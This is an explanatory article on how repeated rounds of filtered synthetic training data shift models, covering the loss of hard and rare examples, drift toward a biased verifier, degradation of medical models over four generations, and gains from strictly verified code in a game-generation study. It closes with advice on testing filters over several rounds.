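Filtering can shift the training data further towards easy problems with each round. In the invented pool, one round cuts the hard share from 50% to 25%, because answers to easy problems pass three times as often. If the trained model also writes the next round's problems in the proportions it trained on, and the pass rates stay the same, each round divides the ratio of hard to easy problems by three. The table shows this case and the case where some of each round's training set is real data, half of it hard.

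| Round | Hard share, no real data | Hard share, 25% real data | Hard share, 50% real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 25% | 31% | 38% |
| 2 | 10% | 22% | 33% |
| 3 | 4% | 19% | 32% |
| 4 | 1% | 18% | 32% |

The hard problems disappear unless each round includes some real data, in which case their share settles at a level that depends on how much is included. Starting every round from the same list of problems would also stop most of this drift, because the filter's effect on one round's problems would no longer carry over to the next.

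A single round can look harmless when the filter is less uneven. With the stronger generator described earlier, the hard share falls only to 45% after one round, which few benchmarks would detect, but it falls to 12% after ten.

Rare examples can disappear even without a filter. If one example in 10,000 concerns a rare disease, a random set of 10,000 has a 37% chance of including none. A model trained on that set has no examples of the disease to learn from, and neither does the next model.

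### When the first round points the wrong way

Filtering can also produce early gains that later reverse. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses a model that retrains repeatedly on its own verified output. In the short term, the model improves because the verifier adds information that the model lacked. In the long term, the model converges to what the paper calls the verifier's "knowledge center", so the gains last only if the verifier is unbiased. A more selective verifier changes only the speed of convergence.

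Suppose the correct value of some quantity is 10, the model's estimate is 4, and the verifier is biased towards answers near 12. If each round moves the estimate halfway to 12, it becomes 8, 10, 11, 11.5 and so on. The error falls from 6 to 2 to 0, then rises towards 2. An ablation of one or two rounds would show a large benefit from the verifier and no sign of its bias.

The early gains can be large. In the paper's experiment with handwritten digits, an image generator that began with 500 real images improved over 40 rounds of filtered retraining until its digits looked comparable to those of a model trained on the whole dataset. In the example above, the final error is still smaller than the starting error. Whether to stop early depends on how the verifier's bias compares with the model's original mistakes.

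### Four generations of medical text

In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (January 2026), He, Xiang and colleagues followed medical models through four generations. Each generation started from the same pretrained model and trained only on text written by the previous generation. The accumulating damage therefore came from the data, not from longer training.

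On 790 clinical notes, the results after one generation depended on the measure. The number of different words fell only slightly, from 18,970 to 18,258, and a standard measure of lexical variety rose, but the number of different medical terms fell from 656 to 464. By the fourth generation, there were 222 different medical terms and 5,850 different words.

Two physicians then corrected discharge summaries until they were fit to use. They changed 56.8% of the text from a model trained on real summaries and 65.4% from the next generation, a difference within the margin of error. For the two generations after that, they changed an average of 87.6%. A test that stopped after one round of synthetic training would probably have missed this increase.

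He and colleagues compared several remedies on radiology reports, using GPT-2, a small, older model. The table gives the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, on real reports after four generations. Perplexity started at about 5.4.

| Training data in each generation | Perplexity on real reports |
|---|---|
| 5,000 synthetic reports | 211.5 |
| Synthetic reports, growing to 25,000 | 346.6 |
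| 25% real reports | 8.19 |
| 25% real reports, with filtering | 8.09 |
| 50% real reports | 6.81 |
| 75% real reports | 6.21 |

Adding more synthetic data made the results worse. Replacing a quarter of it with real reports removed most of the damage, and the filter then barely helped on this measure. The filter compared each synthetic report's embedding with those of real reports and kept the closest 75%. The filter also favored unusual real reports, so the comparison changed which real reports were used as well as which synthetic ones.

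The filter looked better on other measures. Models trained with it used 93 different words instead of 43, though these counts are erratic, since the model trained with no real data used 62. For synthetic chest X-rays, filtering at 25% real data improved a measure of image quality by 40% in the fourth generation, close to the result of using 50% real data without a filter. He and colleagues conclude that filtering makes real data more effective but can't replace it. They didn't try the filter without real data, so its effect alone is unknown. The filter also favors typical reports rather than checking whether reports are correct.

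### Three rounds of verified code

In *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (July 2026), Zhou, Jiang and colleagues found that filtering synthetic code can also make a model better with each round. They trained Qwen3-14B to write complete video games from one-paragraph descriptions, starting with 111 reference projects. In each round, the latest model wrote eight games for each training description, and a strict check kept those that the game engine could launch without errors. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the reference projects plus the kept games.

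They tested each model on 25 descriptions from kinds of game absent from the training data. A separate LLM judge, not used in training, also counted the games that launched and matched their descriptions.

| Model | Own games in its training set | Games that launch cleanly | Games that launch and match the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 8.8% | 5.0% |
| Round 1 | 67 | 13.6% | 7.4% |
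| Round 2 | 123 | 30.9% | 12.4% |
| Round 3 | 186 | 42.2% | 14.4% |

Repeating the training with three seeds gave launch rates similar to the original results, at 13.3%, 26.4% and 43.7%. A one-round ablation would have measured a gain of about 5 points, whereas three rounds produced a gain of 33. The rounds build on each other because a better model generates better training data. When Zhou and colleagues trained on 67 games from a later model instead of the first one, a single round reached a launch rate of 22.4%.

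A lenient check removed the gain. It only opened each project and ignored most errors, so it accepted 887 of the first model's 888 games, though only 73 launched cleanly. After one round of training on 67 games chosen this way, 54 of them broken, the launch rate was 8.6%, no better than at the start. Zhou and colleagues ran the lenient check for only one round, so the fair comparison is with the strict check's 13.6% after one round.

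The table also shows some sign of the drift towards the verifier that theory predicts. At the start, about 57% of the games that launched also matched their descriptions. By round 3, if the two columns describe the same games, only about 34% did. The number of good games still nearly tripled, but the model improved most at what the filter checked.

To measure the harm from a less accurate filter, Zhou and colleagues trained a 4B model on programming problems with reliable tests. They kept the problems and the number of examples fixed and varied the share of training solutions that were correct.

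| Correct solutions in the training set | Gain in problems solved (points) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 |
| 75% | 5.37 |
| 50% | 3.59 |
| 25% | 1.89 |

The gain was almost proportional to the filter's precision, and recall mattered much less. Hiding three quarters of the correct solutions to every problem changed the result by 0.03 points, while making a quarter of the examples wrong lowered it by 1.58. Recall matters this little only when enough correct solutions remain for each problem, which the experiment's design guaranteed. A real filter with low recall would also drop some problems entirely.

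Training on solutions that passed at least half the tests, but not all, added 2.1 points, compared with 5.2 for solutions that passed every test. In the Cohere experiments, however, a looser threshold often helped, probably because Cohere's tests were synthetic and often wrong, so a failed test was weaker evidence of a bad solution.

Models smaller than the 14B one also improved, but the gains shrank with model size. An 8B model went from 3.5% to 17.0% in three rounds, and a 4B model from 2.0% to 4.2% in one.

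### How much real data is enough

Zhou and colleagues always trained on a mix of reference projects and the model's own output. The reference projects made up 62% of the training set in round 1, 47% in round 2 and 37% in round 3. The pipeline also had a strict outside check and used the same game descriptions in every round. The medical models in the pure-synthetic condition had none of these three protections. The study can't show which of them prevented collapse, or whether the gains would have continued if the share of reference projects had fallen further.

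He and colleagues suggest that at least 50% to 75% real data may be necessary, but the best share can be much lower in a test over one round. Niklaus and colleagues varied the synthetic share of their pretraining mix from 10% to 90% and got the best scores between 60% and 80% synthetic, or 20% to 40% real. They used a separate generator and trained once, so errors could not accumulate over rounds. The best mix for one round may therefore be a poor choice for a pipeline that trains repeatedly on its own output.

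To test a filter for repeated use, a developer should run the filtered arm, its random control and an arm with more real data for at least three rounds, with each arm generating its own data. Three rounds with three seeds per arm take 27 training runs. The developer should also track skills that the filter doesn't check and count rare kinds of examples in every round, since both can decline while the main score rises.
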